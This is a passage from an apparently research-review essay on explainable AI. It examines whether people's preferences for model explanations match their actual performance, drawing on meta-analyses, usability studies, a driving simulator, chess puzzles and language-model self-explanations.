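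Analysts were nevertheless more confident with the real explanations. They said they were sure of their decisions at least 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. They were also more confident than with the random and irrelevant features, so they evidently noticed that those explanations were worse, although their decisions with them were about as good.

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that unrealistic design choices can produce misleading conclusions about explanations. Their result is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which choice mattered. The change of outcome measure can't be the whole reason, because accuracy didn't improve this time either. The lower rate of fraud, the option to refer a purchase or the analysts' extra experience could be responsible, or the first result may have been a fluke.

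The experiment could also have missed real effects. A set of 500 purchases contains only about 75 frauds, and a few expensive ones can change regret a lot. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data and ending with the useless explanations, so practice may have made the later conditions look better. They also got no feedback on their decisions, which they said was an important difference from their normal work. Three analysts is a tiny sample, though they were the only ones available for the job.

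### Averages over many experiments

The newest meta-analysis of this question is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). XAI stands for explainable AI, and a meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Haag found 27 articles in which people chose between options themselves, and excluded studies that asked them to predict the model.

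He measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary. If the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
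| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. In the example, explanations would add about 1 percentage point, and perhaps less, because the studies with a high risk of bias reported the largest gains (0.28 on average). Without those studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

A small average effect could include some explanations that help a lot and others that do harm. The effects varied between studies, but removing five of the 68 comparisons eliminated most of the variation. Explanations can also have opposite effects when advice is right and when it is wrong, as in Khanna and colleagues' study. Overall accuracy combines these effects, and the meta-analysis can't separate them.

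Haag found no significant differences between lists of important features, examples and counterfactuals. Buçinca and colleagues' success with examples may therefore not be typical. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments, one with tabular data and one with text, in which examples improved overall accuracy and highlighting important features did not. The task, the AI's accuracy and the quality of the examples may matter more than the type of explanation.

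Haag's studies mostly predate current chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered only generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better on average than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

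People also gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This looks more favourable than Haag's result, and than Vaccaro and colleagues' own 2024 meta-analysis of mostly older AI, which found no significant benefit from explanations. But the new comparison is between experiments, not between people with and without explanations in the same experiment, so the AIs that gave explanations may have been better models or had easier tasks. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Haag's figures are better evidence for the effect of explanations themselves, although they may not hold for current language models.

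### Defining value by the decision

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may be a bad explanation, or the task may have left it little room to help. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference. They define an explanation's value as the improvement it allows in a stated decision. The researcher has to specify the possible actions, a, the possible states of the world, s, how likely each state is, and a score, u(a, s), for taking each action in each state. The value to real people is then

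behavioural value = average u(a, s) with the explanation − average u(a, s) without it,

where people in both groups have the same input and model output. This is an ordinary experimental comparison, except that it uses the score that matters for the decision. What the framework adds is a way to judge whether the result is large or small, using the ideal reasoner from their proof, who gets everything out of the information she has. She would score

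R(X) = average over inputs x of [the highest expected u(a, s) given x].

Without information about individual cases, she would take the same action every time and score

R(∅) = the highest expected u(a, s) from any single action.

Guo and colleagues call the difference, R(X) − R(∅), the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain by fully using the information about each case.

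This example uses their biopsy decision again, with the same scores: 1 for finding disease, 0 for a needless biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. In an invented group of 100 patients, 40 have the disease. X-rays show a shadow in 40 patients, 32 of whom have the disease, and no shadow in the other 60, 8 of whom have the disease.

Without X-rays, the ideal reasoner orders no biopsies and averages 0.5, since ordering one for everybody would average only 0.4. With X-rays, she orders a biopsy for each patient with a shadow. She scores 32 points for those patients and 30 for the rest, an average of 0.62. Suppose physicians who see the X-rays and the model's output order 40 biopsies and find 25 cases of disease. They score 25 + 60 × 0.5 = 55 points, or 0.55 per patient. With an explanation that highlights the shadows, they also order 40 biopsies but find 29 cases, so they average 0.59.

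| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without X-rays | 0.50 |
| Physicians without the explanation | 0.55 |
| Physicians with the explanation | 0.59 |
| Ideal reasoner with X-rays | 0.62 |

The explanation raised the physicians' score by 0.04, more than half of the 0.07 they could have gained. If they had already scored 0.61 without it, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.01, and researchers would have learned little about the explanation from a disappointing result. Before showing anyone an explanation, researchers can estimate the possible gain by having a few people make the decision without one.

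The ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation, so her expected score stays at 0.62. If she has everything the model uses, even the model's output doesn't improve her expected score. The theoretic value is therefore the same for every explanation of this kind, so it can't show which one is best. Researchers still have to test explanations on people who overlook shadows or misjudge what the shadows mean.

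Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly on their own. Highlighting important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgements, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Checking this before the experiment might have led researchers to choose a different task.

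A positive behavioural value doesn't prove that the content of the explanation helped. In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because any highlighting made people read more carefully or take the model's advice more seriously. If so, choosing the right words added only about 3 of the 10 points. The definition needs a placebic control to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation at all.

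### Explanations that serve no single decision

One objection to this definition is that many explanations aren't made for a single decision. A hospital may give the same explanation to a doctor choosing a treatment, an engineer looking for faults and a patient who wants to know what happened. Even one doctor may weigh a missed disease differently for a young patient than for an old one, so there is no single correct score.

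In a decision like the biopsy, the score determines how likely disease must be before it makes sense to act. Guo and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to calculate the value of information for every such threshold. If one explanation contains more useful information than another at every threshold, it is more informative for every possible decision about that disease. Often, however, each explanation is better at some thresholds, so neither is better overall.

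They also suggest reporting the lowest value across all thresholds, which seems too strict. In the example, the chance of disease is 80% with a shadow and 13% without one. A physician who orders a biopsy whenever the chance is above 10% would order one for everybody, so the X-ray is worthless to her. Under the lowest-value rule, the X-ray would be worthless in general, even though it helps anyone with a threshold between 13% and 80%. It would be more useful to report the values for real users' thresholds.

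Jessica Hullman explains the proposal in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, where readers raised other objections. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for her diagnoses may refuse to use a tool she can't check. An explanation could then be valuable even if it slightly worsens the decisions of those who use the tool. Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time unaided, 90% with an unexplained tool and 88% with an explained one. If they use the unexplained tool in a fifth of cases when offered it, and the explained tool in four-fifths, they will be right in 82% of all cases when offered the unexplained tool and 86.4% when offered the explained one. Researchers can meet this objection without changing the definition if they let people choose whether to use the tool and then score all their decisions.

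Another reader's objection is harder to answer. In the reader's example, an AI advises a student not to major in physics because she would be more likely to regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students will enrol out of indignation. Measured by regret, the explanation made their decisions worse. But they may care about more than regret, and without the explanation they could not have known that the decision involved anything else. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover explanations that show the researcher has specified the wrong decision.

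## How often do preference and performance disagree?

With ordinary software, people usually prefer the version they perform better with, though there are many exceptions. The evidence on explanations of machine-learning models is thinner. It comes from separate experiments, several of them small, which show that stated preference and performance can disagree. Because these experiments aren't a representative sample, they don't give a reliable estimate of how often that happens.

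### Two answers from interface research

Researchers who study computer interfaces studied this question first. Nielsen and Levy, in *Measuring usability* (1994), compared preference with performance in 57 published studies and found that users preferred the system they did best with in about three quarters of cases. If each study compared two systems and the measures were unrelated, we would expect them to agree in half of cases.

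The result in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007) looks much less encouraging. Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data behind 386 suitable papers and obtained 73 usable sets. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness (for example, making few errors) and satisfaction, the average correlation between the two was 0.164, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.23. Squaring this gives 0.027, so differences in effectiveness would account for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The correlation between efficiency (mostly speed) and satisfaction was only slightly higher, at 0.196.

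Both results can be true because they are based on different comparisons. Nielsen and Levy counted how often the two measures favoured the same system, since the papers they reviewed didn't report enough statistical detail to do much more. Hornbæk and Law calculated how strongly the two measures were correlated, using each person's result on each task when they had that data.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose people succeed at 80% of tasks with interface A and 70% with interface B. They give A an average rating of 4.0 and B an average of 3.5, and the ratings of each interface have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that, on either interface, people who succeed and people who fail give the same ratings on average. A wins on both measures, so Nielsen and Levy would count this as agreement. But if half of the results come from each interface, the correlation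 between success and rating is

(0.05 × 0.25) ÷ (0.433 × 1.031) = 0.03.

The numerator multiplies each interface's distance from the overall average success rate (0.05) by its distance from the overall average rating (0.25). The denominator multiplies the standard deviations of the individual results. Individuals differ so much that the difference between the interfaces barely affects the correlation, even though it is real and would show up clearly in the averages of a large study.

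Conversely, success and ratings can go together among individuals even when people prefer the interface they do worse with. Suppose that people who succeed rate an interface two points higher than people who fail, but everyone takes a point off A because it is ugly. A's higher success rate adds only 0.2 points to its average rating, while its looks subtract a full point, so its average is 0.8 points lower than B's.

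Hornbæk and Law found a weak correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction, but it was positive in 86% of the studies. It was also large enough to matter in practice. In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, people made errors about 18% of the time with the interfaces they didn't prefer and 13% with the ones they did, so choosing the interface users preferred would, on average, have led to fewer errors.

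### The answer depends on when people give their ratings

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, challenged the low correlations. They collected data from 90 usability tests with a total of 2,286 users. Most of the tests involved everyday work, such as filing an expense report. Some asked users how satisfied they were after each task, and others asked once at the end. The table compares these two measures of satisfaction, using each person's average results over the whole test.

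| Performance measure | Correlation with ratings after each task | Correlation with ratings at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Time taken | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Errors | −0.45 | −0.16 |

The minus signs mean that slower and more error-prone users were less satisfied. The figures in the last column are close to Hornbæk and Law's, and most of the studies in Hornbæk and Law's sample asked about satisfaction only once or twice per person. The two groups' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. A rating given straight after a task is more closely related to how that task went.

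Averaging also affects the correlation. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of 0.41 between satisfaction and completion across the people doing a single task, but 0.68 when they first averaged each task's results over everyone who did it. As in the invented example, averaging removes much of the variation between individuals.

In an experiment reported in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings*, people's confidence in their answers, recorded while they worked, predicted their performance better than the ratings they gave afterwards. Timing may explain only part of this difference, because the two kinds of rating may also have measured different things.

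### The case for measuring both

Some researchers thought early on that usability tests should keep preference and performance separate. Bailey (1993), in *Performance vs. Preference*, reviewed studies in which people performed well with systems they disliked or badly with systems they liked. He also reported two studies in which designers' own preferences poorly predicted users' performance. He recommended choosing whether to optimise preference or performance, because there is usually no time to do both, and testing performance whenever it matters.

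In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk had 87 people look up information to solve 20 programming problems, and found almost no correlation between how fast people worked and how good their solutions were. They concluded that researchers should measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately and not expect them to correlate. Hornbæk and Law later found small but fairly consistent correlations among all three, which weakens that conclusion slightly. They also found no significant effect of task complexity, which undercuts the earlier suggestion that the measures diverge more on complex tasks.

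A small correlation between preference and performance is still a reason to measure them separately. If preference picks the better system three times out of four, a designer who relies on it will choose the worse one a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable for the layout of a menu but not for a system that helps people prescribe drugs. Some of those wrong choices will reduce performance only slightly. *Perceived System Predictability* cites an experiment by MacLean and colleagues in which people preferred a slower way of entering data, but only if it was no more than 20% slower.

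Even a moderate correlation wouldn't make preference and performance interchangeable. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* describes a statistical analysis of data from 325 of Sauro and Lewis's users. The analysis sorted the measures into two groups, one containing time, errors and completion and the other containing the ratings. The groups were related, but neither could replace the other.

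### Choosing explanations in a driving simulator

In their driving study, Silva and colleagues asked people which explanations they liked and recorded the mistakes they made. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each intersection, a digital assistant recommended a direction and explained why. About 30% of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers had taught participants to spot these by their explanations, which relied on something irrelevant, such as the weather.

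In the first experiment, 30 people used explanations in three formats: sentences, highlighted images and decision trees. The researchers made all of them by hand, so the results are about the formats rather than the methods that usually generate them. People ranked the sentences first, the images second and the trees last, and all the differences were significant. The sentences also led to significantly less overreliance than the images, so preference and performance agreed for those two formats.

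The trees did better than their ranking suggests. People took longer to read them, but a smaller share of their mistakes came one after another. The researchers think a tree makes it easier to see what went wrong and avoid repeating it. That is plausible, although people might also have been more careful with a format they found difficult. In either case, dropping the trees because people disliked them would have meant losing this advantage.

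Silva and colleagues also found no sign that people did best with the format they liked best. People who preferred the images, for example, did not do better with them. With only 30 people, split into three groups of unknown size, the study could easily have missed an effect. But the result fits the interface research, where the most popular system is often the best one, although individual preferences are a poor guide to individual performance.

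The second experiment tested what happens when software acts on preferences. After each intersection, people said whether they wanted more explanations of the kind they had just received. One version of the assistant used these answers to choose the format. A second version, called "balanced", also tracked which formats had led to mistakes. It predicted where the driver was about to go. If she seemed likely to choose correctly, it favoured the format she liked, and otherwise the format that had worked best for her.

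Preference and performance conflicted directly when an assistant chose explanations purely by preference. People said yes to these explanations more often (p = 0.02), but they also accepted more wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took more unnecessary steps to reach their destination (p = 0.04).

But the evidence is not very strong. The 60 participants each compared the balanced version with one of four alternatives, which leaves about 15 people per comparison if the groups were equal. The researchers also tested several outcomes, so a few p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 would not be surprising by chance alone. The experiment suggests that following preferences alone is worse than also taking performance into account. It doesn't show that following preferences is worse than ignoring them, because nobody compared the preference-based version directly with randomly chosen formats.

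### Placebic explanations in chess

In the driving study, people preferred one condition but performed better in another. A subtler problem arises when people perform better with one explanation but report no difference. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, looked for this in chess puzzles, with the same kind of placebic control they used in their Social Security experiment.

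Participants practised on up to ten puzzles and then attempted five test puzzles without help. Each puzzle involved one of two tactics, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. When someone made a wrong move during practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation. Another got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. The third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

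The score for each puzzle was

1 ÷ √(moves × seconds).

The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129 on the test, the score for solving a puzzle with the minimum of two moves in 30 seconds (1 ÷ √60). The group without explanations averaged 0.110, equivalent to two moves in about 41 seconds, and the group with placebic explanations averaged 0.102, equivalent to about 48 seconds. The group with useful explanations scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations.

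As in the Social Security experiment, none of this showed up in the survey answers. Participants rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the program, and how well the program explained its moves. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these (p = 0.504, 0.851 and 0.213). If anything, people who got useful explanations rated the program slightly lower on how well it explained its moves.

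The survey groups had 29, 32 and 35 people, so the study would have missed a true difference in satisfaction of half a standard deviation about half the time, and its result doesn't prove that people were equally satisfied. The performance result has weaknesses too. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This probably didn't favour any group, since each kept about 56% of its attempts. But the 208 remaining attempts came from only 70 people, and the analysis seems to have treated every attempt as independent, which would make the p-value too low.

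Shymanski and colleagues also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but found that they did not. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. This experiment therefore did not support the common worry that any explanation will please people.

### Feeling able to predict a model

A question more specific than satisfaction might track performance better. To test this, Schuff, Adel and Vu developed a questionnaire in *Perceived System Predictability* (July 2026) about how predictable a system feels. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. Of all the ratings, this one ought to be the most likely to track how well people predict a model.

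In the first study, 200 people saw examples of an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was, and the ratings changed as expected. The second study used a real program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. Another 200 people saw 20 reviews with the program's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new reviews.

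Of the 200 participants, 150 saw the reviews with no explanation, with a heatmap of the important words or with a bar chart of the same information. Some could also type in their own sentences. The other 50 saw no explanations and worked with a program whose word scores the researchers had randomly altered, which made its outputs harder to predict.

| What the researchers changed | How predictable the program felt | How well people predicted it |
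|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | More predictable | No significant difference |
| Random changes to the word scores | No significant difference | Worse |

People shown heatmaps felt better able to predict what the program would do, but there was no sign that they predicted it better. People given an erratic program predicted it worse but didn't seem to notice. With only 25 people in each group, small effects could have gone undetected.

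The heatmaps also lowered trust compared with the bar charts, even though they made the program feel more predictable. So whether preference and performance agree can depend on which feeling the researcher asks about.

Across individuals, the simple correlation between feeling able to predict the program and actually predicting it was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. But in a statistical model that accounted for trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program predicted it somewhat better (p = 0.01), and people who trusted it more predicted it worse.

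These results can fit together because the two feelings tend to occur in the same people, with a correlation of 0.558. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented weights, that accuracy rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of felt predictability and falls by 0.5 for each standard deviation of trust. The simple correlation between felt predictability and accuracy would then be

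0.3 − 0.5 × 0.558 = 0.02.

People who feel that the program is predictable also tend to trust it, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

The positive result is still fragile. When the researchers reversed the regression and used accuracy to predict the feeling, with the same other factors, they found no significant relationship (p = 0.14). The two p-values would have been identical in an ordinary linear regression, but the researchers fitted flexible curves, so the result seems to depend on the shapes of those curves. At most, the feeling is a weak indicator of how well someone can predict a model, and a researcher would also have to measure trust to use it.

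### Plausible explanations from language models

Language models are good at writing plausible explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) tested whether the more plausible ones also help people better predict what the model will do.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, yet it led people to the wrong prediction.

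The researchers tested this on a larger scale in four steps:

1. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Each did this in two ways, with the explanation before the answer or after it, so every question had four explanations.
2. Language models wrote about ten related questions for each explanation.
3. People judged what answer the explanation implied for each related question, or whether it implied none. They could infer an answer a little over half the time.
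4. The researchers compared these answers with what the model actually said.

The share of matches, called simulation precision, averaged between 77% and 84% for the four kinds of explanation, where guessing would give about 50%. Other people rated how plausible each explanation was. Across the four explanations of the same question, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, so plausibility ratings were almost no help in identifying which of the four would lead to the best predictions.

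Noise may be part of the reason. Each explanation's precision rested on about six questions, so a single extra mismatch would lower it by about 17 percentage points, much more than the gap between the best and worst kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues argue against noise because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388, but that only addresses noise in the ratings, not in precision.

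Noise of this sort shrinks a correlation but doesn't remove it. If the plausibility scores had a reliability of 0.4 and the precision scores only 0.2 (the second figure is a guess), a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as

0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.14.

This is still more than ten times what the researchers found, so a strong relationship seems unlikely, at least among explanations as similar in quality as these. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative.

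However, high precision doesn't show that an explanation helped, because nobody made predictions without one. The follow-up by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison without explanations. When language models wrote the related questions, as in Chen and colleagues' study, people were right 53% of the time both with and without the explanation. They had to answer every question, including those the explanation didn't bear on, which probably explains much of the gap between 53% and Chen and colleagues' figures.

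### The results side by side

The table sorts the main comparisons into three groups. Preference and performance agree if they favour the same explanation and disagree if they favour different ones. The third group contains cases where only one changed detectably or the two had no clear correlation. It includes several experiments from earlier sections.

| Study | What people reported | How they performed |
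|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | |
| Silva and colleagues | Ranked sentences above highlighted images | Accepted less wrong advice with sentences |
| Towers and colleagues | Rated videos highest | Identified the agent's goal most often with videos |
| **Disagreement** | | |
| Silva and colleagues | Ranked decision trees last | Made the fewest consecutive mistakes with trees |
| Silva and colleagues | Said yes more often to explanations chosen by preference | Accepted more wrong advice with them |
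| Buçinca and colleagues | Preferred rules when making decisions | Accepted more wrong advice with rules |
| Towers and colleagues | Rated reward forecasts lowest | Got the second-most right answers with forecasts |
| **No detectable relation** | | |
| Shymanski and colleagues, chess | Similar ratings for useful and placebic explanations | Did better after useful ones |
| Shymanski and colleagues, Social Security | Similar ratings for useful and placebic explanations | Made smaller errors after useful ones |
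| *Perceived System Predictability* | Felt more able to predict with heatmaps than bar charts | Similar accuracy |
| *Perceived System Predictability* | Did not notice that the program was more erratic | Lower accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Rated some explanations as more plausible | Plausibility almost unrelated to precision |
| Hase and Bansal | Rated some explanations higher | No evidence of greater accuracy with those |

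In this table, preference and performance more often show no detectable relation than disagree outright. A designer who chooses the explanation people like best will make them worse at the task if the two conflict, but won't affect performance on average if they are unrelated.

The rows can't be turned into a percentage of disagreements, because several come from the same participants and a study with more outcomes has more chances to produce a mismatch. The two agreements come from studies that also produced disagreements, so neither study can be classed simply as one or the other.

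### Why published studies may overstate disagreement

Researchers sometimes run these experiments because they expect a mismatch. Shymanski and colleagues state that they wanted to highlight the pitfall of relying on satisfaction. That aim will have influenced their choice of task and explanations, though it doesn't make their data wrong. A placebic explanation is an obvious choice for showing that people can be satisfied with something useless, but it isn't typical of the options designers have to choose between.

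Disagreements are also easier to notice in the literature than agreements. Suppose that 100 studies measure both preference and performance, and the two agree in 75 of them. If abstracts mention every disagreement but only a third of the agreements, someone who searches abstracts will find 25 of each and conclude that preference predicts performance no better than chance. There is no direct evidence on how large this effect is for explanations, but it would be surprising if there were none, since agreement is less newsworthy.

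Chance creates further disagreements. Suppose explanation A is truly better than B on both measures, by 0.3 standard deviations, and researchers test each explanation on 30 people. B will come out ahead on any one measure about 12% of the time. If the errors in the two measures are independent, they will point in opposite directions in

2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21%

of studies, even though preference and performance never truly disagree. Some of the mismatches in Nielsen and Levy's count may have arisen this way. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting a disagreement only when both differences are statistically significant, as they were in the driving study.

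There is also a bias in the other direction. Researchers who collect only ratings cannot discover that people performed badly with the explanation they liked, and someone who has invented a new kind of explanation has little reason to look for such a result. Nobody knows how many disagreements ratings-only studies miss.

Hornbæk and Law's method avoids much of this selection bias. They requested data from every suitable study in eight journals and conference series over three years, regardless of its findings, and most of those studies weren't about the relationship between preference and performance. But they could use data from only 19% of the studies, and researchers with tidy results may have been more willing to share. The explanation studies in the table were not sampled this way. Estimating a reliable rate of disagreement would require raw data from a broad set of experiments that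 happened to record both preference and performance.

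## Why do preference and performance disagree?

People may misjudge which explanation helps them because they go by how easy, familiar or polished it seems. Noisy measurements can also hide real agreement between preference and performance. Few experiments on explanations have isolated a single cause of the disagreement, so some of the best evidence comes from classrooms and studies of everyday objects.

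### Effort

People may dislike the effort of working something out even when they learn from it. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that effort affected which explanations their participants preferred, but the clearest evidence comes from physics teaching. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 Harvard students. In lectures, an instructor solved example problems while students filled in a handout. In active classes, students tried the same problems in small groups before seeing the same solutions. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. Each group had a lecture on one topic and an active class on another. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test.

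Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower (p < 0.001 for both). If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student after an active class outscored about 68% of students after a lecture, but rated her learning lower than about 71% of them rated theirs.

The researchers blame this partly on effort, which students may mistake for a sign of poor learning, but they didn't vary effort on its own. The lecturers had tried to be as fluent as possible, and 15 of the 17 students interviewed afterwards found the active classes disjointed by comparison. Students may have disliked the interruptions more than the hard work. Once the researchers accounted for how effective students thought the instructor was, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. That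 seems to favour fluency over effort, but only weakly. If students form one overall impression of a class and repeat it in every answer, adjusting one rating for another will remove the effect of the class whatever caused it.

A similar experiment with 146 medical students found no overall conflict between felt learning and test scores. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) found that active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and felt learning by 0.56. The sessions may have been less of a struggle for these students because they had only a minute or two to discuss each question and had already done team-based learning in their first year. Even so, felt learning was a poor guide to who had benefited. Among students with above-average grades, it rose by 0.48 standard deviations, while test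 scores rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05.

The decision tree results from Silva and colleagues' driving simulator fit the effort account, since people disliked the trees and read them slowly but made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. More effort doesn't always improve performance, though. In the apartment experiments, the eight-feature formula took the most work to use, and people were worst at predicting the model's output when they used it.

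### Felt understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each one works and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they rated it lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

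Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using explanations of an AI. Participants saw a table of loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers tested 107 people online and 40 over video with a moderator, and asked them several times to rate their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The averages were:

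| When people gave the rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted it | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanation. On the eight prediction questions, the online participants got an average of 2.66 right and the moderated group got 2.85. Six questions had five options and two had three, so someone guessing would get about 1.9 right on average.

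Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, point out that people often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even if nothing has happened in between. That probably isn't the main reason ratings fell here, because the online participants' ratings barely moved until they saw their results, which suggests they were reacting to a bad mark. Trying to explain the model, which is supposed to expose the illusion, lowered ratings significantly only when a moderator was present.

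Meyers and colleagues also found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. A lower rating may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence as well as the discovery of a particular gap. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses another possibility, that people asked how a device works at first answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it. Chromik and colleagues reduced this risk by explaining what ratings of 1, 4 and 7 meant.

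Overconfidence can make preference and performance disagree only if some explanations inflate people's confidence more than others. If people overrate their understanding by the same amount whichever explanation they see, the best explanation will still get the highest rating.

Some evidence suggests that clear explanations get more credit than they deserve. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on what four kinds of explanation did and did not tell them. A counterfactual, for example, doesn't show how important each feature is. People best understood the actual content of lists of important features and pictures of how the output varies with the input. But they were also more likely to draw conclusions that these explanations didn't support, and those who did so were overconfident.

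### Plausibility

People can like an explanation because it matches what they already believe, even if it misdescribes the model. Ribeiro and colleagues' bad classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap of that model highlights the snow, which looks wrong to people. A made-up heatmap that highlighted the wolf's face would look right but misinform them. If the model had relied on the wolf's face, the faithful heatmap would also have been plausible. Plausibility should therefore mislead people most when a model works in ways they don't expect, which is also when they most need an explanation.

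Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared highlights made by people with highlights computed from a language model. They had 40 people answer questions about short passages and either highlight the words that supported their answers or explain their answers in writing. Then 136 other people each judged whether eight answers, four of them wrong, were right. The researchers told all 136 that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations.

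People rated the human highlights as more helpful than either kind of machine highlights. The gap was larger for integrated gradients, at 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Yet people judged 72% of answers correctly with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people approve of highlights that mark the words they would have chosen themselves. In support of this, people rated the quality of human highlights above that of integrated gradients only when the answer was right. But people also found it about as helpful when the software highlighted only the answer. The machine highlights were more scattered, so people may simply have liked highlights that took them straight to the relevant place. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing equally compact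 highlights that differ in whether they match people's expectations.

The study also found that people who trusted the AI more tended to judge its answers less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. The researchers worry that convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. That may be true, but judging the answers well may also have lowered trust. Participants rated their trust at the end, and someone who has just caught an AI making four mistakes in eight answers has good reason to distrust it.

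The correlation also depends on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trusting person accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones, while a sceptical person accepts 90% and rejects 65%. With an AI that is right half the time, the trusting person judges 69% of answers correctly and the sceptic 77.5%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the trusting person scores 92.2% and the sceptic 87.5%. The same two people would therefore produce a negative correlation between trust and performance in a study using the first AI and a positive one in a study using the second.

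### Length and fluency

Fluent delivery can make people feel that they have learned more when they haven't. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video. Some saw a fluent lecturer, and others saw one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the second lecturer expected to remember less but remembered just as much. This experiment is better evidence about fluency than the physics classes, where the students' activities also differed.

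Length seems to have a similar effect on people's confidence in language models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A dislike of effort does not easily explain this, since longer texts take more work to read. People may take length as a sign of knowledge.

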